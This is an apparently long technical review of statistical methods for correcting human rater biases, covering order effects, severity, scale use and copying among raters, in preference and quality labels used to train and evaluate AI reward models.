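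The correction began with rater bias, a participant's habit of rating everything too high or too low. The next step stretched the ratings back out to undo compression, which makes ratings differ less than the gaps being rated do, for example because people avoid the ends of the scale. Only the last step used the order of the ratings.

A regression can predict the true gap from a weighted sum of the current rating and earlier ones. If a large gap makes the next one look smaller, the previous rating gets a positive weight, which raises the estimate after a large gap. A lookup table instead stores the average true gap for each combination of current and previous ratings, so it doesn't assume that the effect is linear. But on a ten-point scale the table needs 100 entries, or 1,000 if it includes one more earlier rating, and many entries would rest on very few examples.

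Mozer and colleagues prefer a conditional random field, which estimates the whole sequence of impressions together. If each rating depends partly on the previous impression, the sixth rating contains some information about how large the fifth gap looked. This model can use that information because it draws on the ratings both before and after an item, unlike a regression on past ratings.

| Correction | Error reduction, experiment 1 | Error reduction, experiment 2 |
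|---|---|---|
| Remove each person's bias | 14.8% | 11.1% |
| Undo compression | A further 4.8% | A further 3.4% |
| Remove order effects | A further 5.0% | A further 4.1% |

The paper reports an error reduction of over 20%, but only about a fifth of the total improvement came from removing order effects. A developer who corrected only bias and compression would get the other four fifths and wouldn't need to know what each rater had seen before. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) take this simpler approach in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*. They estimate each person's bias and overconfidence from images of blood cells with known labels, and ignore the order of the images when correcting the ratings.

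### Using test questions as known values

For AI responses, the closest substitute for a known value is a test question, an item with an agreed answer that developers mix in to check raters' work. In *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches*, Zhuang, Parameswaran and colleagues (2015) used them to correct a related problem, in which people who see several items on one screen judge them against one another.

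One model assumes that a worker sometimes judges each item separately and sometimes ranks the whole batch, then marks the top few. The ranking follows the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two items. The test questions show how often workers rank instead of judging separately, and how many items they tend to mark when they do. A second calculation uses those habits to estimate the right labels for new items.

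Zhuang and colleagues applied this to LinkedIn comments that workers had labeled as acceptable or inappropriate in batches of five, and that experts had also labeled. The model learned from 1,099 batches and inferred labels for 651 comments that appeared in another 5,267 batches. It estimated that workers had compared comments with one another about 21% of the time. When they did, they usually marked none of the five as inappropriate and occasionally marked one.

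The correction found 87% of the inappropriate comments, while a majority vote found fewer than 80%. A much simpler fix, which kept the votes but used the test questions to choose how many a comment needed to count as inappropriate, found about 85%. The correction was most useful when test questions were scarce. With only 100 training batches, its score on a combined measure of missed comments and false alarms stayed at 90%, while the simpler fix's score fell to 75%.

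Zhuang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which collecting more labels made the majority vote worse on the combined measure, because the extra labels shared the same bias. Their correction did well, but the simulated workers followed its assumptions exactly.

A developer could build similar test questions for preference labels by taking two identical responses and adding a factual error to one. The better response would be known, but these pairs would be easier to judge than most real pairs. Order effects on umpires were larger for close calls, so a correction learned from easy pairs might be too small for hard ones.

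### Correcting ratings without known values

Mozer, Link and Pashler (2011), in *An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure for Improving the Reliability of Human Judgments*, replaced known values with repeated ratings. They call their algorithm iterated impression inference, or I3. It assumes that each rating is a weighted sum of the current impression and recent impressions and ratings. With one step of memory, the model is

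R(t) = b0 + b1 × I(t) + b2 × I(t-1) + b3 × R(t-1) + noise,

where R(t) is the rating at position t and I(t) is the impression behind it. Neither the weights nor the impressions are known at the start, so the algorithm alternates between them.

1. Have the same person rate each item several times, with different items before it.
2. Use the item's average rating as a first guess at the person's impression of it.
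3. Treat these guesses as correct and estimate the weights by regression.
4. Treat the weights as correct, calculate the impression that each rating implies, and average the results for each item.
5. Go back to step 3 with the new impressions, and stop when the numbers no longer change much.

Consider a person whose ratings follow the rule

R(t) = I(t) + I(t-1) - R(t-1).

If the impressions are 8, 2, 4, 8, 6 and 4, and the first rating is 7, the ratings are 7, 3, 3, 9, 5 and 5. The first rating is one point too low, so the second is one point too high to compensate, and the errors keep alternating.

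Suppose the first and fourth items are both W, and the third and sixth are both Y. If the weights are known, each new estimate is the current rating plus the previous rating, minus the first guess for the previous item.

| Position | Item | True impression | Rating | First guess | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | 8 | 7 | 8 | None (no previous item) |
| 2 | X | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 + 7 - 8 = 2 |
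| 3 | Y | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 + 3 - 3 = 3 |
| 4 | W | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 + 3 - 4 = 8 |
| 5 | Z | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 + 9 - 8 = 6 |
| 6 | Y | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 + 5 - 5 = 5 |

The two estimates for Y average to 4, so one pass recovers every impression. Averaging the ratings without correcting them gave the right values for W and Y, because their errors canceled, but it left X and Z only 2 points apart when the real difference was 4. Real data would be noisy and the weights unknown, so six ratings would be far too few.

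Without repeated items, the same ratings would fit many different series of impressions. The person might have made no errors, with impressions of 7, 3, 3, 9, 5 and 5. Impressions of 9, 1, 5, 7, 7 and 3 would also produce these ratings. Only the true series gives W the same impression both times. The spacing also matters, because if W had returned after two positions instead of three, both of its ratings would have contained the same error and the repeat would not have helped identify the true series.

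Mozer, Link and Pashler tested I3 on ratings of the gaps between dots, the appeal of films judged from their posters, and the morality of various actions. It improved the estimated impressions in all three. The dot gaps are the strongest evidence because their true values are known. A film's true appeal to a particular person can't be checked, so an improvement there shows that the estimates were more reliable, not that they were correct.

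### A correction or one more round of ratings

Once each item had about four ratings, I3 improved the results about as much as another round of ratings would have. A developer with four rounds could therefore get roughly the benefit of a fifth by using I3 instead of collecting more ratings.

That benefit is modest and shrinks as ratings accumulate. If errors were independent, adding a fifth rating would cut the random error in an item's average by 11%, and adding an eleventh would cut it by 5%. The first four rounds are also hard to collect because I3 requires them all to come from the same person, while the HelpSteer3-Preference labels for each pair came from different people.

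A new round by new raters also averages out personal taste, because the ratings of someone who loves bullet points are combined with those of people with different tastes. I3 can't do this. It would only estimate that rater's own taste more precisely. For a developer who wants to know what most people prefer, a label from another rater is usually more useful than a fourth label from the same one.

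Another round of ratings removes order effects only if the raters see the items in a new order. In Mathur and colleagues' translation data, the raters saw them in the same order.

### Correcting too much

Raters may respond to everything they have seen so far, instead of mainly to the last item. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* assumes that people score each item by its rank among the items up to that point. On a scale from 0 to 1, the item at position t gets the score

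r / (t + 1),

where r is 1 if it is the worst so far and t if it is the best. The first item always gets 1/2, because there is nothing to compare it with.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rater sees the worst of five responses first, then the three best, and finally the second-worst. The first response gets 1/2. The last beats only the first, so it gets 2/6, or 1/3, and appears worse than the worst response.

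In one test, fifty people rated five circles of different sizes in the same order. Afterwards, 25 of them remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but the ratings given by 16 of those 25 didn't reflect this.

The paper's correction rebuilds the ranking one item at a time. For the final score of 1/3, it finds the rank out of five that would produce that score. That rank is 2, so it correctly places the item just above the worst one.

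Raters usually have some idea of what to expect before they start, so the correction includes a setting for how many items to treat them as having already seen. A larger number means a smaller correction.

In one experiment, 240 people rated five circles, and each of the 120 possible orders appeared equally often. The raw scores ranked the circles well, while the correction adjusted them too much, especially when it assumed little prior experience. In experiments with deliberately difficult orders, the correction did better than the raw scores, though in one of them it had to assume prior experience equal to 5 or 10 earlier items. When it assumed none, it reversed the direction of the errors.

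These results favor random order over correction when a developer can choose. The correction's setting also matters, but the paper doesn't test a way to choose it without known answers. It suggests adjusting the setting until two people who saw the same sequence produce similar rankings. That could fail if both people have the same bias, because their rankings would already be similar without any correction.

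The paper recommends using the corrected ranking to flag cases for review instead of using it to replace the raw ranking. If an AI response's corrected and raw ranks differ sharply, a developer could have a new rater judge it after a different set of responses.

### Extending the correction to pairs

For pairwise choices, the rater equation adds history terms to the Bradley-Terry model, so a developer could fit it and then remove those terms. No published study appears to have tested this on preference labels for AI responses, so the method below is a derivation.

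Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model in similar ways. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) lists versions that allow for order effects and for characteristics of the items or the judges. "Order effect" here usually means an advantage for whichever item comes first within a pair. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes versions in which a judge's choices are related because they involve the same item, which helps separate a lasting taste from stickiness.

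For a choice between a left and a right response, the model with history is

logit P(choose left) = (r_left - r_right) + h + a × (previous label) + k × (own earlier choice on this pair).

Here h is the rater's habit. The coding is the same as before, with left in place of A. An earlier choice counts as left if the rater chose the response that is now on the left.

A developer would fit all these terms together, using labels from raters who each saw the pairs in their own random order and were shown reminders of earlier choices at random. In reward-model training, the extra terms go inside the sigmoid in the usual loss. The developer then predicts preferences with h, a and k set to zero. Since the reward model outputs only r, this means keeping it and discarding the extra terms.

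In the earlier example, a was -0.28 and every rater had just chosen the side where A now appeared. An ordinary reward model would have estimated A's lead at 0.12 instead of 0.40. The model with history attributes the missing 0.28 to the previous label and restores the full lead.

This works only if something else limits the gap. If each pair has a single label and the model can choose any gap for that pair, it can fit the labels perfectly for any value of a. Having several raters label each pair solves this if they rated different pairs just before it. A reward model also helps because it has to give similar texts similar scores, so it can't assign every pair an arbitrary gap. But a very large reward model that memorizes its training pairs would lose this protection.

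Correcting for stickiness requires the k term. Suppose k is 1 and a rater who chose A sees the pair again. The model assigns an 80% probability to another choice of A, compared with 60% for a fresh judgment. If the rater does choose A again, the label raises the estimated gap by only half as much as a fresh label would, because the model had already assigned that choice a higher probability. If the rater switches to B, the label lowers the gap by a third more than a fresh choice of B would. The correction therefore keeps repeated labels but gives them less weight when they match the rater's earlier choice.

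If k comes from comparing visible and hidden reminders, the correction will still treat consistency as a real preference when raters remember their choices without a reminder.

### The same method in perception research

The closest published test is in *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions* (Fründ, Wichmann and Macke, 2014). In experiments like these, people make hundreds of simple choices, such as which of two intervals contained a brighter patch. Researchers then plot a curve of choices against signal strength. The curve's threshold is the signal strength people need to reach a given accuracy, and its slope is how quickly accuracy improves as the signal gets stronger.

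Fründ and colleagues added a person's last seven responses and the last seven correct answers to the model. Estimating 14 weights would have been unreliable, so they assumed that influence fades over time in a few simple patterns, which left six numbers to estimate. To test whether history mattered, they shuffled the trials 2,000 times and refitted the model. They then set the history weights to zero to get a corrected curve, which they compared with an ordinary one.

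Even trained observers showed strong effects of history. On hard trials, past events explained a substantial fraction of the variation in the quantity that drives choices in the model. Yet the correction hardly changed the slopes or thresholds. The history effects pushed people toward the right answer about as often as away from it, so they mostly averaged out.

*Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics* found a similar result in simulations based on a ferret's responses to sounds. The average detection threshold was nearly the same with and without effects of earlier trials (46.3 and 46.6 decibels). When the researchers made these effects large compared with the animal's internal noise, the curve became flatter, as it would with extra noise.

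The Bradley-Terry model behaves the same way. If a were 1 and A's side had won the previous pair half the time, an ordinary model would estimate a true gap of 0.4 as 0.32 and a gap of 2 as 1.67. Both estimates are too small, but the better response still scores higher.

This lets a developer compare the correction with buying more labels. For a true gap of 0.4 and an a of -0.28, knowing a exactly would improve the estimate about as much as collecting 2% more labels. If a were 1, it would help about as much as 26% more labels. Adding a fourth rater to three provides 33% more labels, so when orders are random and a is small, a developer would do much better to hire the fourth rater.

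With a fixed order, more labels can't remove the error, so the correction could help far more, but a is also hardest to estimate in that case. Borrowing a value from another task can make the estimate worse. Suppose the true a is -0.08, as in the sentence task, and every rater has just chosen A's side. The labels would put A's lead at 0.32 instead of the true 0.40. Correcting with the event task's -0.28 would raise it to 0.60, which is further off than the uncorrected estimate. In general, subtracting an estimated bias helps only if the estimate lies between zero and twice the real bias.

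### Where these corrections break down

AI responses differ in many ways at once, whereas gaps between dots differ only in length. Suppose a rater reads an accurate but rude response, followed by a polite one with a factual mistake. Contrast could make the second response look even more polite and even less accurate. If the two effects cancel in the overall score, a model that represents the rater's view of each response as a single impression would show no order effect, even though the rater's reasons for the score had changed. If the next response is both more polite and more accurate, the same model would apply the wrong correction.

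A developer could ask for separate scores on accuracy and tone and correct each one, but those scores can influence one another. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) found that when people scored restaurant reviews and personal profiles written by workers, their judgments on one criterion affected their judgments on another. A rater's previous score on the same response might therefore affect the next score as much as any score on the previous response does.

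Methods that rely on repeated ratings are less reliable when people remember their earlier answers. In the I3 example, the person rated W as 7 the first time and 9 the second. If they had remembered the 7 and repeated it, the two ratings would have matched, and the algorithm would have treated the first rating as error-free. It would then have left the errors in the next two ratings uncorrected as well. A longer delay between ratings reduces this risk but gives the person's opinion more time to change.

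The model also has to include the right part of a rater's history, since one that includes only the last label will miss a habit of balancing the last five. Strong judgments may also affect later ones more than weak judgments do, as *Adaptive History Biases Result from Confidence-Weighted Accumulation of past Choices* argues for perceptual decisions. That study also separated the influence of earlier choices from that of the physical responses used to report them. A similar separation would matter if raters chose responses with keys, since they might repeat a keypress without preferring the same side.

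A developer can check the model by splitting the labels by the previous choice and fitting each group separately. If a single value of a is enough, the log-odds of choosing left should differ between the groups by 2a, whether the pair is close or clear-cut. A difference that appears only in close pairs would mean the model is wrong. The developer can also compare models with different memory lengths by testing how well each predicts labels it wasn't fitted to.

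Finally, good responses may tend to follow good responses, for example because a developer replaced the AI system with a better one halfway through the project or grouped easy prompts together. Suppose the true qualities of neighboring responses have a correlation of 0.5, and a third of the variation in ratings is noise. Each extra point on the previous rating would then predict a third of a point more on the current one, even if the raters judged every response independently. A developer who subtracted that third of a point would be removing real differences in quality.

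Controlling for quality removes only part of this false effect if the measure of quality is noisy. Raters may also learn that good items come in runs and rely more on what they have just seen, so a value of a estimated from shuffled pairs may not apply to ordered ones. Conversations are especially difficult because their turns can't be shuffled. A developer could instead show some raters a single turn with the text before it, and compare their labels with those of raters who worked through the whole conversation.

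## How can a rater's severity and scale use be separated from response quality?

Suppose half of a company's raters give AI responses an average score of 6 out of 7, and the other half give similar responses an average of 4. Each rater's scores vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 1, and no score affects another. If an analyst pools all the scores, each extra point on a rater's previous score predicts half a point more on the current one. This apparent pull toward the previous score comes entirely from differences in severity, so the analyst has to account for severity before estimating anchoring, as Mozer and colleagues did by removing each person's bias.

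Raters' scores may still follow their previous scores after a correction for severity. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to exam essays in China. Raters received the essays in random order, and the statistical model included a separate severity term for each rater. Scores were still 1.79 points higher on a 20-point scale when all nine previous scores had been high than when none had. Adding each rater's average score and two other characteristics to the model barely changed this difference (1.69 points). But a rater who is lenient for one afternoon will also give many high scores in a row, and a single average per rater doesn't capture that.

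### What cancels in a comparison

If a rater's severity is constant, it cancels out when that rater compares two responses, but not when a developer builds a preference pair from two raters' scores. A response that got a 5 from a harsh rater may be better than one that got a 6 from a lenient rater.

Differences in how sharply raters distinguish good from bad don't cancel even within a comparison. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models them by letting the scale of the Bradley-Terry model vary. In simplified form,

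P(A over B) = sigmoid(s × (r_A - r_B)).

If response A is better than response B by 0.4, a rater with s = 0.5 picks A 55% of the time, and a rater with s = 2 picks A 69% of the time. If each of them labeled a different pair with that same gap, a reward model that fitted the labels exactly would learn a gap of 0.2 for the first rater's pair and 0.8 for the second's.

### The many-facet Rasch model

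Exam researchers have separated severity from quality since the 1980s with the many-facet Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to ratings of AI systems. In words, their version is

log [P(score k) / P(score k - 1)] = quality - difficulty - severity - threshold_k.

The left side is the log-odds that the rater gives a score of k instead of the score just below it. Four terms determine it:

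- **Quality** is the latent quality of the response.
- **Difficulty** belongs to the criterion, since a high score for accuracy may be harder to earn than one for coherence.
- **Severity** belongs to the rater, and a higher value makes every high score less likely.
- **Threshold** is how hard it is to move up from one particular score to the next.

In this example, two raters score responses from 1 to 3 on a single criterion with a difficulty of 0. The scale's thresholds are -1 and 1. One rater is lenient (severity -1) and the other is harsh (severity 1). The table shows the average score each would give to many responses of the same quality.

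| Kind of response | True quality | Lenient rater's average | Harsh rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | Not rated | 2.0 |
| Y | 0 | 2.4 | Not rated |
| Z | -1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The raw averages put Y above X, although X is better. We can detect the error because both raters scored Z, which averaged 2.0 with the lenient rater and 1.3 with the harsh one. In this model, those averages mean that quality minus severity is 0 for the lenient rater and -2 for the harsh one, so the harsh rater's severity must be 2 points higher. Y's average of 2.4 with the lenient rater corresponds to a difference of 1, which would be -1 with the harsh rater. X's average of 2.0 with the harsh rater corresponds to 0, which puts X ahead by 1.

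Without Z, the same scores could also mean that the two raters are equally strict and Y is better. Even with Z, the model can only estimate relative severity, because adding 1 to every quality and every severity doesn't change any probability. Analysts have to fix the zero point, for example by setting the average severity to 0.

The thresholds describe how a rater uses the scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the same thresholds for every rater in a group, which corrects severity but not scale use. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater separate thresholds so that they can also measure centrality, a tendency to stay in the middle of the scale. If a rater with a severity of 0 has thresholds of -3 and 3 instead of -1 and 1, a response with a quality of 2 gets the top score 27% of the time instead of 72%. Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate centrality.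 One passage in their paper reverses this relationship, but the measure they use, the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, correctly increases with centrality.

### A new ranking of OpenAI's summarizers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare 19 sources of news summaries. Most of the sources were AI systems, but the others included human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. Fifteen raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

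At least two raters scored 371 of the summaries. Their weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These values are low partly because so many scores were 7, which makes chance agreement common. Raters gave exactly the same accuracy score 69% of the time. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also showed strong centrality.

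T5 had the highest raw average rating of the AI systems, followed by a system trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. The Rasch model changed this order substantially, moving two systems trained with human feedback up. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that harsh raters had made some systems look weak and lenient raters had made others look strong.

That conclusion depends on the adjusted scores sharing a scale, and they may not. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each of the 19 sources, each with its own zero point, and they report no step that links the results. They tried a joint model with the source as an extra term but could not estimate it. If each separate model sets the average severity of its own raters to 0, a source with unusually harsh raters will still have scores that are too low compared with the other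 sources.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, warn that separately fitted scales aren't directly comparable. To compare hate-speech ratings by people and by AI models, they shifted one scale until a question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both. In other analyses, they fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from human ratings, then estimated the AI models' severity on that scale. For the summaries, the raters could link the scales. If a rater's severity is 0.8 in one fitted model and 0.3 in another, the analyst can shift one scale by 0.5, provided the rater was equally strict with both systems. A shift aligns only the zero points, and Sachdeva and Boudol's two scales still spaced the most extreme questions differently.

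A large change is also surprising because most of OpenAI's raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Part of the change also appeared in a simpler model with no rater terms, which moved a system trained with human feedback into second place among the AI systems. Correcting for raters can't explain that part, which may come from the separate scales or from the way these models stretch differences near the top of the scale, where most of the scores were.

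A safer analysis would fit one model to all the summaries, with a single severity for each rater, and then average the estimated quality of each system's summaries. Until someone does this, the reanalysis is good evidence that the raters differed but weak evidence about which system was best. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call it a proof of concept. The ratings were used to evaluate finished systems, so the reanalysis also doesn't show that severity affected a reward model.

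### A calibration line for each rater

The Rasch model needs responses that several raters have scored, but people who rate their own conversations with an AI system may have none in common. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses a reward model's score as the common yardstick instead. For each rater, the method fits a line:

rating = slope × reward model score + offset + noise.

The offset measures severity and is lower for harsher raters. The slope measures scale use and is smaller for raters who stay near the middle of the scale.

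A line based on a few ratings is unreliable, so the method moves it toward the population average, which statisticians call shrinkage. For the offset,

adjusted offset = w × (rater's own offset) + (1 - w) × (population offset), where w = T / (T + V).

A rater's estimated offset is multiplied by w = T/(T + V), where T is the variance of true offsets between raters and V is the uncertainty in this rater's offset. The slope has a similar formula. Raj tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated AI responses from 0 to 100. There, T is about 116 and V is about 552 divided by the number of ratings. With 6 ratings, w is 0.56, so a rater who seems 20 points harsher than average is treated as 11 points harsher. With 50 ratings, w is 0.91, and the same rater is treated as 18 points harsher.

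| Calibration | Root-mean-square error on held-out ratings (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| A separate line for each rater, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

The last result is 8.58% better than using one line for everyone. The test held out one fifth of the ratings at a time from the same 1,394 people, so it measures how well the method predicts more ratings from a known rater. The result doesn't apply to new raters, who have no line yet. The gain was 7.55% when Raj predicted later ratings from earlier ones, and 5.88% when whole conversations were held out. The smaller gain with whole conversations held out suggests that part of the original gain came from things that ratings in one conversation share, such as the topic or the rater's mood.

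Most of the improvement came from correcting for severity. Adjusting only the offset reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for adjusting only the slope. The offset correction helped even after Raj scrambled the reward model's scores, because knowing that someone usually gives scores around 80 is useful whatever they are rating.

However, an offset measures more than severity. A PRISM rater who asked easy questions may have received better answers, and the offset will include any part of that difference that the reward model misses. PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, is a cleaner test because 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts, enough for everyone to have rated every prompt. The method reduced the error there by 9.66%, but adjusting the offset alone made predictions worse, so results from the two datasets differ on how much severity matters by itself.

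Raj's method only converts the reward model's scores into predicted ratings, without retraining the model. A line with a positive slope can't change which of two responses scores higher. Accuracy on preference pairs was 68.34% with and without the individual lines, and best-of-N would pick the same response either way.

In a separate experiment, Raj used corrected scores to relabel preference pairs, then trained new AI systems directly on the relabeled pairs. Accuracy on pairs from unseen people rose by about 9 points for one system and 13 for another. But if the correction can't change the winner of a rater's pair, uncorrected scores would have produced the same labels. The gain may therefore come from replacing the raters' choices with the reward model's, rather than from the correction.

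The method also helped little on MultiPref, a dataset in which people compared two responses on a five-point scale. It reduced the error by only 0.47%, although Raj's formula had predicted a 17.96% reduction. Raj attributes the gap to the formula's assumption that differences between raters follow a bell curve. Another reason may be that a rater's severity cancels out when they compare two responses.

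One line per rater also can't capture how a rater changes from topic to topic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) studied rater inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms and concluded that it depends on the combination of rater and topic rather than being a stable personal trait. Demographic and psychological characteristics did not predict it.

### Severity that depends on order

All the models so far treat severity as constant. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) lets it change over time and assumes that a rater's severity in each period is related to their severity in the previous one. This would help with the lenient afternoon in the essay example, but it doesn't estimate the effect of the item the rater has just seen.

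Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add that effect. Leaving out the terms for individual questions, their model is

log [P(score k) / P(score k - 1)] = D × (quality - current severity - threshold_k)

current severity = usual severity + c × (quality of the previous item) + noise

log D = rater's usual sharpness + effect of position in the sequence.

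D measures how sharply the rater separates good items from bad ones. It can rise as raters practice and fall as they tire, along a smooth curve that they all share. The noise term measures consistency, because a rater whose severity jumps from item to item has a larger noise variance.

The weight c measures anchoring and differs between raters. If c is positive, a good item makes the rater stricter on the next one (contrast), and if c is negative, it makes the rater more lenient (assimilation). These signs are the reverse of those for a in the rater equation. Unlike a, c applies to the previous item's estimated quality rather than the score the rater gave it, so the model suits contrast better than the gambler's fallacy, which depends on that score.

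Mignemi and colleagues applied the model to 100 people who each smelled 10 odors and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible they were. The researchers knew the order in which each person smelled them. For some people, the estimate of c had an absolute value above 1, which would mean that the previous odor affected the score more than the current one. But the 95% intervals for these estimates included zero, which isn't surprising with only nine transitions per person. Adding the order effects improved a measure of predictive fit by 14 points, whereas adding terms for each rater's bias toward particular odors and for how each odor fared on particular questions had improved it by about 1,500.

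The clearest order effect in the odor data was practice, with people separating the odors about 28% more sharply by the eighth or ninth odor than at the start. In a second dataset, five examiners scored 30 dental students, and every interval for c included zero. Nobody had recorded the scoring order, so Mignemi and colleagues used the order of the data file.

The model did better in simulations, where the true values were known. Five simulated raters had c values of 0, 0, 1, -0.8 and 0.5, and three of them scored each of 30 subjects on 30 questions. The dynamic model's error in estimated quality was 15% to 19% lower than that of a similar model that ignored order, but 2% to 5% higher when the simulated data had no order effects. It estimated c with a typical error of 0.10 to 0.16.

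That precision would be too low for the small effects in real labeling. In Mathur and colleagues' translation data, a good rater's score moved by only about 3% of a change in the previous score. The simulations also had 90 scores per subject, generated from the model's own assumptions, whereas a pair in HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five labels.

### Which distortions each model removes

| Model | Severity and scale use | Anchoring | Stickiness | Conformity |
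|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-facet Rasch with separate thresholds | Removes both if raters overlap | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Raj's calibration lines | Reduces both, but may also absorb taste and topic | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Uto's drift model | Removes severity, including slow changes | Remains, but is harder to confuse with drift | Remains | Remains |
| Mignemi and colleagues' dynamic model | Removes both if raters overlap | Removes the effect of the previous item's quality, given enough data | Remains | Remains |

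Conformity can also prevent these models from correcting severity. Suppose a harsh rater sees and copies a lenient colleague's scores on the responses they both rate. The model can compare the two raters only on those shared responses, so it will estimate the same severity for both and leave the harsh rater's low scores on all other responses uncorrected.

Stickiness makes these models overconfident about both a response's quality and the rater's severity, because they count a remembered score as a new one.

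## How can labels be corrected when raters influenced one another?

Three raters who all prefer response A are strong evidence for A only if they judged it separately. Say that each of them, working alone, picks the truly better response 70% of the time, and that A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand. If A is better, all three pick it with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. If B is better, all three mistakenly pick A with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The chance that A is better is therefore

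0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 93%.

If the second and third raters copied the first, the developer has only one judgment, and the chance is 70%. The three labels look the same whether the raters copied or judged independently, so a correction has to use information about how the raters came to agree.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene developed the standard way to combine labels from several raters. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their model treats the true label of each item as hidden and gives each rater a table of error rates. For pairs of AI responses, a table might show that a rater picks the left response in 90% of the pairs where it is better, but the right response in only 70% of the pairs where that one is better. The table captures both the rater's accuracy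 and their bias toward the left response.

Like I3, the algorithm for correcting order effects, the model alternates between two unknowns, here the true labels and the tables. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labeled for states such as boredom and engagement, used these steps:

1. Estimate the most likely label for each item from the raters' labels.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
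3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is over.

This lets a good rater outvote two weaker ones. If a rater who is right 90% of the time picks A and two who are right 70% of the time pick B, A still has a 62% chance of being better.

The Dawid-Skene model needs enough labels to estimate how accurate each rater is. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, compared it with a majority vote on a task where raters decided whether one sentence followed from another. With five labels per item, Dawid-Skene was right 89.9% of the time and the majority vote 84.5%. With two labels per item, Dawid-Skene was slightly worse (75.7% against 76.9%).

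All of this depends on conditional independence. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, gives the assumption as a formula, which for three raters is

P(three labels | truth) = P(label 1 | truth) × P(label 2 | truth) × P(label 3 | truth).

When raters judge independently, they agree only because they are responding to the same truth. Given the true label, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The 93% in the opening example comes from multiplying the raters' probabilities as if they were independent in this way, which is wrong when raters copy one another.

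### Why followers look accurate

Copying also distorts the error tables, because the model has no outside measure of accuracy and scores raters by how well they agree with their peers. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels."

In a hypothetical case, five raters all label the same large set of pairs. One is right 70% of the time, two always copy that rater, and the other two judge independently and are right 80% of the time. The first three never disagree, so the model fits best when it treats their shared label as the truth and estimates their accuracy at 100%. The two independent raters match that label only 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), so the model ranks them last even though they are the most accurate.

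The final labels repeat the first rater's choices and are right 70% of the time. If the developer had discarded the copies and taken a majority vote among the other three raters, the labels would have been right 86% of the time.

Even followers who really are accurate, like the late raters in the cascade example, add little new information, and Dawid-Skene estimates only accuracy.

### Adding a term for the visible verdict

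One way to correct the labels is to include the votes raters could see in the model, as the rater equation does with its m term. A developer can estimate m by hiding peer labels from a random group of raters, then use it to estimate how much each visible vote influenced the next label.

In the opening example, an accuracy of 70% corresponds to a quality gap of 0.85 between the responses. If m is 1 and the second rater sees a vote for A, that rater picks A with probability 0.864 if A is better and 0.538 if B is better. A second vote for A then multiplies the odds that A is better by only 1.6 (0.864 / 0.538), compared with 2.3 for an independent vote. If the second rater picks B instead, that vote multiplies the odds that B is better by 3.4 (0.462 / 0.136). It is stronger evidence than an independent vote because a rater needs a stronger opinion to go against a vote they can see.

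| How later raters behaved | A's chance after three votes for A | A's chance after one vote for A, then one for B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged independently | 93% | 50% |
| Felt the pull of visible votes (m = 1) | 86% | 41% |
| Copied an earlier vote 40% of the time | 82% | 50% |
| Always copied | 70% | Cannot happen |

The third row assumes that raters who don't copy judge independently. Under that assumption, a dissenting vote can't be a copy, so it counts the same as an independent one. The developer needs to know which kind of influence affected the raters, because the answers in the two middle rows differ for the same votes.

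A simpler correction is to give later votes less weight, because later raters had more votes to copy. But this also reduces the weight of later votes that disagree with earlier ones, and the table shows that those should keep at least their full weight. A developer who uses this correction should discount only votes that agree with the ones the rater saw.

### Corrections developed for online ratings

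Researchers have tested corrections for herding mostly on product reviews. The cleanest test came from the California Report Card, a website that asked people to rate political issues. Users rated issues before and after seeing the average rating, which gave researchers an independent rating and an influenced one. They fitted a curve that predicted the first rating from the second, and it reduced the measured bias by 76.3% in a dataset of 9,390 ratings. Some users may have stuck to their first answers, in which case the test understates how much the average influences people who rate only once.

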